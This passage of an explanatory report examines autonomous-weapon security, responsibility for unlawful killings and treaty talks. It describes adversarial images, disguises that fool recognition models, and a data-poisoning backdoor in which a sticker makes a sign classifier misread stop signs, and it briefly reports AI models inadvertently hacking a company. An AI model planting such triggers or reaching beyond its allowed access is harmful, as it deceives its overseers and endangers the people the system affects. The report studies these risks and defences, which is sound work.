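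The proofs depend on assumptions. DARPA assumed that the hardware worked correctly and ruled out physical attacks, and the proofs did not guarantee that messages would get through jamming. Such assumptions can be wrong. In 2018 researchers revealed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let programs on many common processors read data they should not have been able to access. CompCert, a verified tool that translates source code into machine instructions, also had errors, although only in parts that its proof did not cover. The failed attacks lasted only six weeks, and a government with several years might succeed.

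For an autonomous weapon, the most serious limitation is that an enemy could still take over the camera program. The helicopter could fly without that program, but a drone that searches for tanks uses it to choose what to attack. An enemy inside the program's compartment could not crash the drone, but might make it attack the wrong vehicle. The geofence would limit where this could happen, unless someone had also spoofed the drone's position.

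The labour required has slowed adoption. Designing and writing seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took about two person-years. The proof ran to 480,000 lines and took another 11 person-years, and improving the tools took nine more. The verified system was only about 10% slower than a comparable unverified one in a standard test. The methods have since spread to an Army robot and an autonomous heavy transporter, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* describes the Air Force's plan to test them on Reaper drones.

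### The supply chain

In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded. Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery. Hezbollah had bought pagers partly to avoid Israeli phone surveillance, so the attack worked against a buyer already worried about security.

Armies also buy parts whose origins they do not know. In 2012 a US Senate investigation identified about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the American military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Most counterfeiters only want money, but their success shows how a part altered for sabotage might get through. The cybersecurity tests that GAO reviewed in 2018 did not cover counterfeit parts.

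Software can also be compromised before it reaches the user. In an attack discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence added malicious code to a product from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and checking its signature would not have revealed the code.

Armies can buy from approved manufacturers, keep a list of every component and its source, and inspect samples. Suppose someone has altered 100 of 10,000 chips. If inspectors test 300 at random and can recognise an altered chip, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With only ten altered chips, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling therefore works better against careless counterfeiting than against an enemy who tampers with a few chips meant for important weapons.

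Isolation is often more useful, because it limits what a bad component can do even if nobody finds it. The malicious camera in the HACMS trial showed this. Isolation helps less if the altered part is the main processor, because the isolation depends on that processor. Cheap attack drones are the hardest to protect, since an army that uses hundreds of thousands of them a month has to rely on commercial parts and cannot inspect many of them.

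### The recognition model

An attacker makes an adversarial input by reversing the training process, keeping the model's internal numbers fixed and adjusting the picture until the label changes. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice. An image classifier had labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence, but it labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

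An enemy can rarely edit the image inside a drone's computer, so experiments that alter real objects are more relevant. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The image-recognition model misclassified the sign in 84.8% of the video frames they tested. But the researchers knew which model they had to fool and used it to design the stickers.

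Attacks are less effective against finished products. When researchers led by the University of California, Irvine, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars, some worked every time against a particular function, but most did much worse than in the laboratory. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so a few misread frames do not matter. A drone that tracks a vehicle over many frames could gain some of the same protection, but it would gain little if the vehicle's disguise worked from every angle.

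Simple tricks may be a greater danger than carefully calculated patterns. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot's software to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Its software had learned what walking people look like, whereas a human guard would have noticed people giggling under a box.

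Something similar may have happened at Russian airfields, where crews laid car tyres on the wings of bombers. An American military technology official said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many recognition models to identify the aircraft. Ukrainian drones still hit several bombers in June 2025, but human pilots were steering the drones.

Deception can also make a weapon attack something it should spare. Decoys are lawful and have long been used in war. A dummy tank in a field only wastes the attacker's weapons, but one beside a house endangers the people inside. A pilot might notice a washing line outside the house and hold fire, whereas software that recognises only vehicles would classify the dummy as a tank and could attack.

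**Data poisoning** is tampering with the data used to train a model, which can happen before the weapon is built. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a sign-recognition model on pictures that included some false labels. The model read ordinary signs well, but it usually mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a particular small sticker on it. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault because none of the test signs had the sticker. Armies that train models on battlefield footage face an extra difficulty because the enemy controls some of what the cameras film, and weekly retraining gives the enemy more opportunities to poison the data.

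Developers can record where each training image came from, restrict who may label it, and compare models trained on different collections of images. If two models disagree sharply about an image, engineers have a reason to inspect it. None of these checks can prove that a model has no hidden trigger.

Developers can add altered pictures to the training data to defend against adversarial inputs, but this gives only partial protection. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best model classified only about 74% of small test pictures correctly after an attacker made slight changes to them. Formal verification can prove that a label will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, but a net thrown over a tank changes thousands of pixels a great deal. It also can't prove that a system will recognise tanks in general, because nobody can write a complete mathematical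 specification of what a tank looks like.

Using several types of sensor makes deception harder, because paint that confuses a camera does not change a vehicle's heat. How much they help depends on how the system combines their readings. Suppose a disguise fools the camera 60% of the time and the heat sensor 30% of the time, and that the failures are independent. The disguise then succeeds 18% of the time if it must fool both sensors, but 72% of the time if fooling either one is enough.

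| Rule for attacking | Chance that a disguise hides a real tank | Chance that a false tank draws an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone reports a tank | 60% | 60% |
| Camera and heat sensor both report a tank | 72% | 18% |
| Either sensor reports a tank | 18% | 72% |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects civilians better but lets more real tanks hide, as does raising the confidence threshold. It helps less if one trick can fool both sensors, as a heated dummy might.

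### What changed in 2026

AI has made it easier to find software flaws and to repair them. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August, technology companies warned in an open letter that AI would soon carry out more frequent and more complicated cyberattacks, but said it was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

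Weapons may benefit less than other computers from the discovery of more software flaws. An internet company can repair a flaw within hours, but a missile in a sealed canister may wait months for an update, and the new software should be tested first. Finding flaws also helps only if somebody fixes them, and one programme corrected only one flaw in 20.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. If such work becomes routine, contractors could verify radios, geofences and update systems that were previously too expensive to verify. People would still have to check that each proof is about the right property, because a proof that a drone stays inside its programmed area is no protection if somebody has programmed the wrong area.

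AI also threatens the cryptography that protects commands and updates. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method. It also described a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. But by December, according to gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), AI companies had told the US government about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use.

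On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat. The agency also wants systems whose cryptography can be replaced quickly, which is sensible because HAWK was itself meant to be a post-quantum method.

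The danger is limited for many small drones, because an enemy who records their encrypted video and decodes it five years later learns little of use. But ships, radars and missiles can stay in service for decades, and some check software signatures with a method built permanently into a chip. An enemy that learned to forge those signatures could write software that the weapon would accept as genuine. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

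The new methods also need more data. A signature at the strength the NSA requires is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 for the older kind it replaces. On a slow radio link of 9,600 bits a second, the new signature takes almost four seconds to send and the old one less than a tenth of a second. The delay is tolerable if the radios exchange signatures once, agree on a shared key and then authenticate each command with a short tag, but not if every command needs its own signature.

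### Should a weapon keep its link?

Removing the radio link protects a drone from false commands and link jamming, which is one reason armies want autonomy. But nobody can then call the drone back if a school bus drives into the search area. Designers can also choose something between a full link and none.

| Design | Can people recall it? | Effect of jamming | Effect of stolen keys |
|---|---|---|---|
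| Two-way link with video and full commands | Yes, and the operator can see why | The weapon loses its operator | An enemy might redirect it |
| Receiver that accepts only a stop order | Yes, if somebody learns of the problem another way | Recall fails | An enemy can stop it but not redirect it |
| Receiver that needs regular permission to continue | Yes, in the same way | The attack stops | An enemy could keep an attack going after its operators want to stop it |
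| No link | No | None | None |

The stop-only receiver seems the best compromise for many weapons that have to operate without video. It does not transmit, so an enemy has no signal to trace, and someone who steals its key can only cancel the attack. Verified software could ensure that the receiver ignores everything except a valid stop order. The receiver's main disadvantage is that the operator gets no video from the weapon, so a second drone or a soldier has to notice the bus.

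Requiring weapons to receive regular permission to keep operating is safer for civilians, but a single jammer could then stop every such weapon in range. Armies facing heavy jamming will probably reject this requirement. Even the ability to cancel an attack can seem too risky to a military. American nuclear missiles have no system for destroying them in flight after a real launch, and a common explanation is the fear that an enemy might obtain the codes.

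Whether a fuller link is worth the risk depends partly on how many mistaken strikes it prevents and how many it lets enemies cause. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and somebody realises in ten cases that the drone is about to attack the wrong target. If the link works in eight of those cases, then on that measure alone it is worth having as long as enemies use it to turn fewer than eight drones against the wrong targets. A single theft could cancel the benefit if all 1,000 drones share one key, but the enemy has to succeed many times if each drone has its own.

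A timer that makes the weapon land or disarm itself and a geofence that confines it to a set area also work without a communications link. They limit how long and over what area a mistake can do harm, but neither can respond to the bus.

### What would show that the protection is good enough?

Earlier sections used repeated trials to estimate error rates. That works for jamming and disguises, where testers can vary the conditions and count failures. It does not work for software flaws, because an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Even 1,000 failed attacks do not show that the next has less than one chance in 1,000 of succeeding.

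A better measure is how much skill and time an attack requires. A red team should get the source code, several captured weapons and months to work, and in some trials it should already control a component at the start, as in the HACMS trial. Testers should also define failure in terms of harm. Crashing a drone into an empty field is much less serious than making it attack outside its area, choose a protected target or ignore a valid recall order.

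The army can also check how thorough the red team is by planting known flaws. Suppose it plants 20, and the team finds 15 of them along with 30 real flaws. If real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, the team has found about three-quarters of the real flaws, so there are about 40, and about ten are still undiscovered. Real flaws may be subtler, so the true number could be higher. Officials should then record how many of the 30 the developer repaired and how long the repairs took.

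To test recognition models, a team with a budget for paint, nets and dummies should change its disguises after each trial, as the marines did. The testers should count missed targets and mistaken attacks. They should also jam the link at unpredictable moments and measure how often a recall order arrives in time.

Networks need to be tested as a whole. DOT&E recommends routine assessments of American missile defence that combine several systems and include the soldiers who operate them. Such assessments would show whether a crew notices false data and whether it can still defend itself after switching off a compromised radar.

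The United States has recently cut the staff who oversee such tests. Positions in DOT&E's cyber assessment programme fell from ten to five in mid-2025 and had recovered to nine by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. Its remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that there was now a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings.

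A weapon can be usable without resisting every conceivable attack. For a drone that hunts tanks over empty ground, it may be enough to show that a compromised camera program cannot take it outside its approved area or past its time limit. That would not be enough near a town, where a deceived drone could kill civilians inside the approved area.

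## Who answers for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon?

A soldier who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. Blame is harder to assign when the weapon kills people nobody meant to attack. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when such a killing is wrongful but it would be unfair to blame anyone for it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps.

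### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. The machine knows that they are surrendering and has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. The argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
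2. It is unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, whose orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and armies should not use such weapons.

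The first premise is about respect for the dead and their families, who are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. The dignity argument is that nobody judges the victim before the attack, whereas Sparrow is concerned with responsibility afterwards. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.

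Few people dispute the fourth premise. States have agreed that machines cannot be held accountable for breaking humanitarian law, according to *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023). The second premise is weaker for today's drones, because engineers can freeze a recognition model before launch and test it. If they left tractors out of the training pictures or hid poor test results, they were negligent, and Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers deserve blame.

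The third premise matters most. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite conclusion from this comparison. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings that followed. On this view, a commander who gives a lethal task to a machine not competent to do it is responsible for the result. That seems right when the commander had reason to expect a bad result, but less so if the machine had passed every reasonable test.

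Another reply is that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance, an arrangement Champagne and Tonkens call a "blank check" in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. This is fairer to the officer because they have volunteered. But volunteering does not make anyone guilty of a killing they could not foresee, so the arrangement justifies resignation and compensation better than it justifies prison.

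Sparrow's argument also applies to few current weapons. Sparrow accepts that the commander remains responsible for a weapon that is unpredictable only in the way that artillery is. A drone that searches for tanks has no goals of its own, so someone is usually morally answerable for launching it, though not necessarily guilty of a crime.

### What a court would have to prove

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision applies. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court took the same narrow view in its case against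 the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

Additional Protocol I, which states enforce through their own courts, requires that the accused acted "wilfully". According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022), the ICRC's commentary interprets this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. If a commander sends a drone to search for tanks and it destroys a bus without the commander ever seeing the target, a conviction would depend largely on what the commander knew at launch.

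| What the commander knew | Guilty under the Rome Statute? | Guilty under Protocol I, as the ICRC reads it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone was practically certain to attack civilians | Yes | Yes, if it killed or seriously injured someone |
| There was a serious, unjustified risk, which the commander accepted | Probably not, though lawyers disagree | Yes, on the same condition |
| Nothing, but a careful commander would have checked | No | No |
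| Nothing, and no reasonable check would have revealed the danger | No | No |

Not seeing the target is therefore no defence in itself. In an earlier example, the first vehicle a drone attacked would be civilian about seven times in ten. A commander who had read that test result and launched anyway would be at least reckless. A commander who never asked for the result would be harder to convict, which gives commanders a reason not to ask.

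A commander who launches many autonomous drones can be almost certain that some civilians will die, yet not expect any particular attack to kill them. If a drone picks the wrong target once in 100 attacks, an army that launches 500 has a 99% chance of making at least one such mistake. If near-certainty of this kind were enough for a conviction, many artillery commanders would be guilty too, so a court would probably ask what the commander knew about the attack in question.

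**Command responsibility** would cover only some unlawful killings by autonomous weapons. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much easier standard to meet, but somebody under the commander must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no intent. SIPRI notes that some lawyers would treat the weapon as a subordinate, but this fits badly with the Rome Statute, which applies only to people. The doctrine would apply to a general who ignored reports that a unit was deliberately sending drones into a market, but not to one whose unit had made an honest mistake.

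A supervisor might also do nothing after seeing the drone turn towards the bus. Marta Bo, a legal scholar whose work is summarised in the Asser Institute's *New publication*, asks whether failing to stop the weapon is a war crime. Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from failing to act when there was a duty to do so, but the Rome Statute's negotiators rejected a general rule like this. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that such liability seems to fit only crimes defined by their result, such as death, whereas the Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct. In some countries, a commander who keeps a working link to the drone could therefore face a charge that a commander who removes the link would avoid.

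### States and manufacturers

A state is responsible when people acting on its behalf break one of its international obligations. It must then stop the violation and make full reparation. The general rules of state responsibility do not require fault, and they also cover failures long before an attack, such as skipping a legal review. But SIPRI warns that some of the underlying obligations may require fault. If the ban on directing attacks at civilians covers only deliberate attacks, an attack caused by a recognition error may not violate it.

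Enforcing state responsibility is harder, because an international court can usually hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. In 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal responsibility.

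The families had less success with **product liability**, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Relatives sued the companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected the claim in 1992, holding that the companies owed no duty of care to people whom the military attacked in an authorised operation, even if the attack was a mistake. American contractors also have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Even a successful product liability claim would make a company pay without holding the commander responsible.

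### Two replies to the responsibility gap

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that people still make the decision to use force even when they take no part in an individual attack, because somebody programs the weapon and somebody decides where and when to use it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects that a law based on individual intent works badly when a drone selects its target while out of contact and nobody can establish afterwards what it detected.

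Schmitt is right that the person who deploys the weapon should usually answer for it. That person can know the area, the time limit and the error rate before launch. But finding a charge is difficult. A commander who carelessly sends a drone into a busy town may violate the duty to take precautions, but SIPRI points out that the war-crimes provisions do not make failing to take precautions a crime.

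The same gap exists for human soldiers. After American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime, because it judged the attack unintentional. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller therefore argues that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that lawyers should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate. When Bo wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. Bo asks whether courts will wrongly hold operators responsible in such cases, but leaves the question open. In some air accidents, the nearest human operators took the blame for failures of automated systems. The recommendation to reprimand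 the Patriot officer after the 2003 F/A-18 shoot-down looks similar.

Simpson and Müller compare weapons with other engineered products. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be, and they call this its tolerance level. Suppose the bridge collapses:

- If someone drove a seven-ton lorry over a bridge limited to five tons, the driver is to blame.
- If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too.
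- If the cause was a flood expected once in 300 years, which the bridge did not have to withstand, there may be nobody to blame.

An army could set a maximum error rate for each kind of terrain. The commander would be to blame for using the weapon on terrain where it had not met that limit, and the developer for falsifying the tests. Somebody would have to count errors across many attacks to judge whether the weapon was reliable enough, because a single wrong strike would not settle this, just as one patient's side effect does not show that a drug is unsafe.

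This is a good way to divide blame, but the comparison with a bridge is imperfect because the people who risk their lives on a bridge also get to use it, and their own government regulates it. Civilians in a town under attack get no benefit from the enemy's drone and have no say in its permitted error rate. Simpson and Müller recognise this and argue that the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. A reasonable minimum would be that it endangers civilians no more than the best alternative the army could use, but no army publishes the figures needed to check that.

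### Control as responsiveness to reasons

"Meaningful human control" is partly an attempt to prevent responsibility gaps before a weapon is used. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

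On this account, people can control a weapon without operating it directly. A drone that hunts tanks in empty desert may satisfy both conditions with no communications link to an operator, because its behaviour fits its users' reasons for destroying tanks and sparing civilians. In a town, the same drone fails the tracking condition if it cannot react to a school bus beside the tank. An officer who approves targets in 48 seconds without the means to check them may fail the tracing condition despite being in the loop.

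Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because it could refer to the reasons that motivate people or to the reasons they ought to act on. A drone that carries out a massacre its user intended responds to that user's motives, so the condition protects civilians only on the second reading. That reading requires designers to settle moral questions on which people disagree.

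The tracing condition can fail when an army divides the work. An engineer may understand the recognition model and a commander may understand the town, while nobody understands how the model will behave there. The account then correctly shows that control is missing, but it does not identify whom to punish. It also sets no threshold for responsiveness. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* finds more practical elements in many definitions, such as understanding the weapon and its surroundings and being able to intervene. These elements are easier to test.

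### Who could answer for Zaporizhzhia?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths of the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But prosecutors might not have to prove anyone intended those deaths. The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian object, even if nobody dies. If the planners knew the petrol station was civilian, they committed that crime when they launched the drone at it, regardless of what the software selected or whether the drone hit a wall first.

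The case would be harder to prove if the planners believed that the station supplied the Ukrainian military. Prosecutors would have to show that the planners knew the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, or knew the station was not a military target. They would need the orders, the intelligence on the station and the names of the people who programmed the route. No published finding identifies those people.

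Their superiors might be guilty under command responsibility if the launch was a crime. According to Meduza, Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May, which would have given commanders about two months to learn what the drones were hitting. The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes on Ukrainian territory although Russia is not a member. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over missile strikes on the power grid, so officers far from the target can be charged, though arresting them is harder.

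Russia's responsibility as a state is easier to establish. Its invasion was unlawful, so the families should not have to prove how the drone chose its target. The Council of Europe set up a register of damage in 2023 that takes claims from relatives of people killed in the war, but registering a claim does not make Russia pay. A claim against Nvidia looks weak because the company made a general-purpose computer that it does not sell in Russia, according to Ruberry, and the drone's makers decided how to use it.

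Sparrow's argument does not fit this attack, because the drone had no purposes of its own and people chose to send it to a petrol station. Those people probably also meet the tracing condition, if they understood how the drone worked. Schmitt's reply therefore applies well to the Zaporizhzhia attack. The responsibility gap would be much wider if a drone had searched open country for tanks and destroyed a bus that nobody expected to be there.

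### Would logging, a duty of care or strict liability close the gap?

Logging would supply evidence without creating any new liability. The most useful record is made before launch and kept at the base: the software version, target class, confidence threshold, area, time limit, known error rate, and the name of whoever approved the attack. It would show what the commander knew even if the explosion destroyed the drone. A second record, on the drone, could keep the final images and scores, but jamming might prevent the drone from sending them. An army could test the logs by staging failures and checking whether outside investigators can identify the cause from the records alone. Logging would also need safeguards to stop the army from deleting embarrassing records.

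**A duty of care** would make it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon without specified checks, such as looking at recent images of the area and reading the error rate for that terrain. Commanders could then no longer avoid liability by not asking about the risks. Some countries already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, according to SIPRI, and others could use military discipline. Prosecutors would need the launch record and an agreed standard for how a careful commander acts.

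The duty should also cover developers, testers and the officials who approve the weapon, or the blame will fall on the most junior person involved. Some prosecutions would still fail. The Asser Institute reports Bo's finding that, in most situations, people working with such weapons might not meet even a lower standard of intent than the ICC's, partly because automation changes what they notice. An offence of negligence would cover more of these cases, but it would be unfair to convict people of missing a danger that the equipment hid from them.

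**Strict state liability** would make a state pay for the civilian harm its weapons cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" along these lines. The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects offers a precedent, since it makes the launching state liable for any harm on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

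The victims would have to prove only whose weapon it was and that it caused the harm. Wreckage can often prove both, although states would need a rule for cases where air defences knock a drone into a block of flats. The payments could also encourage accuracy. The Vincennes settlement allowed $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage. If states paid that amount for each death, a type of drone that wrongly killed one person in every 100 attacks would cost an average of $3,000 more per attack, which is about the price of one interceptor drone of many types. Reducing wrongful deaths to one in every 1,000 attacks would save $2,700 per attack.

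Of the three proposals, strict liability would do most for bereaved families, because it covers even accidents that nobody could have foreseen. But it would not give them someone to blame, which Sparrow thinks they are owed, and a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war. A duty of care backed by launch records would identify more of the people who deserve punishment. Neither would help much against a government that refuses to hand over suspects or pay.

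## Can rules on autonomous weapons be agreed and checked?

Strict liability, a duty of care and a ban on weapons that target people would all require agreement between governments. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW agreed only to spend two more years drafting an instrument, which may not be legally binding. Checking compliance could be harder than reaching agreement, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software. Experience with landmines and cluster munitions suggests that a treaty can do some good without the main military powers, but compliance is easier to check for those weapons because inspectors can find and count them.

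### The talks from 2013 to 2025

In 2013 Christof Heyns took the issue to the Human Rights Council, and the CCW's parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts. They set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies and that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons (Transformer). By the 2021 review conference, many countries wanted a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the opponents (Jeremy Kahn, *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, 2021), and any one of them could have blocked a ban.

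The consensus rule gives every party a veto over procedure as well as substance. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. The convention's newest protocol dates from 2003 and deals with explosives left behind after a war.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

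| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's work |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. The other opponents in 2026 were Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

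The latest vote referred to an "instrument", which need not be binding, so it does not show that 163 states want a treaty. Counts of states that support negotiating binding rules are lower but rose quickly. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 in early September, of which 70 were CCW parties and could vote there. Stop Killer Robots published a count of 98 in November, but according to Jurist it includes states that were only open to such talks.

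### What the experts agreed in September

The Group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, according to the United Nations (2025). It met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, its chair, presented the contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, in a session that the United Nations transcribed:

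- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement for control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them;
- steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

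The final text is weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the changes.

| What the Group removed | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No agreed test for judging weapons that use machine learning |
| References to design and development | Duties fall mainly on those who use the weapons |
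| International law other than humanitarian law | Human rights law, which governs policing, drops out |
| The reference to ethical considerations | The text no longer acknowledges objections such as the argument from dignity |

The first deletion probably matters most. According to the ICRC, the draft would have required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja notes that the Group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" but never agreed on it. Even if the phrase had stayed, governments would have had to decide how many errors are too many, as they would under the ICRC's own proposal.

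A headline in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026)) suggested that the standard for human control had dropped. That seems fair, though the requirement survived. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

Some states accepted the text only on their own interpretation of it. Before the adoption, Turkey stated that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant, direct human control over a weapon. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript, though inspectors might well want to see both.

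### Does the definition cover a whole network?

Paragraph 25 of the report refers to weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that this wording could cover much more than a drone. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), instead described a "functionally integrated combination", which Sari takes to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. The new wording does not include this test. On his reading, the earlier wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data.

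Suppose a radar detects a vehicle, a drone photographs it, software at a headquarters identifies it, and another program orders a battery to fire. If nobody intervenes, these components have together identified, selected and attacked a target. Ten minutes later, a different radar and battery might do the same. Sari concludes that people cannot always know in advance which components will make up the weapon.

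The word "capable" widens the definition further. Read literally, the definition could include a sensor that has never contributed to an autonomous attack but could do so. A state might then have to conduct an Article 36 review of a radar or an analysis program that is not itself a weapon. Sari doubts that the Group clearly intended this.

In den Bosch said the new phrase had the same meaning as the old one and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. That reading is plausible, since a radar alone cannot attack anything. But a narrow definition would let an army put identification in one computer, selection in another and the warhead somewhere else, and say that none of them was an autonomous weapon. A reasonable compromise would be to count any component whose output helps determine which target the weapon attacks, which would include the headquarters software and exclude most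 weather stations.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the review conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. The negotiations were to produce a draft protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days and a draft within one year.

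Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, and some details come from unnamed delegates, but the successive drafts show how the mandate shrank.

| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
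| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
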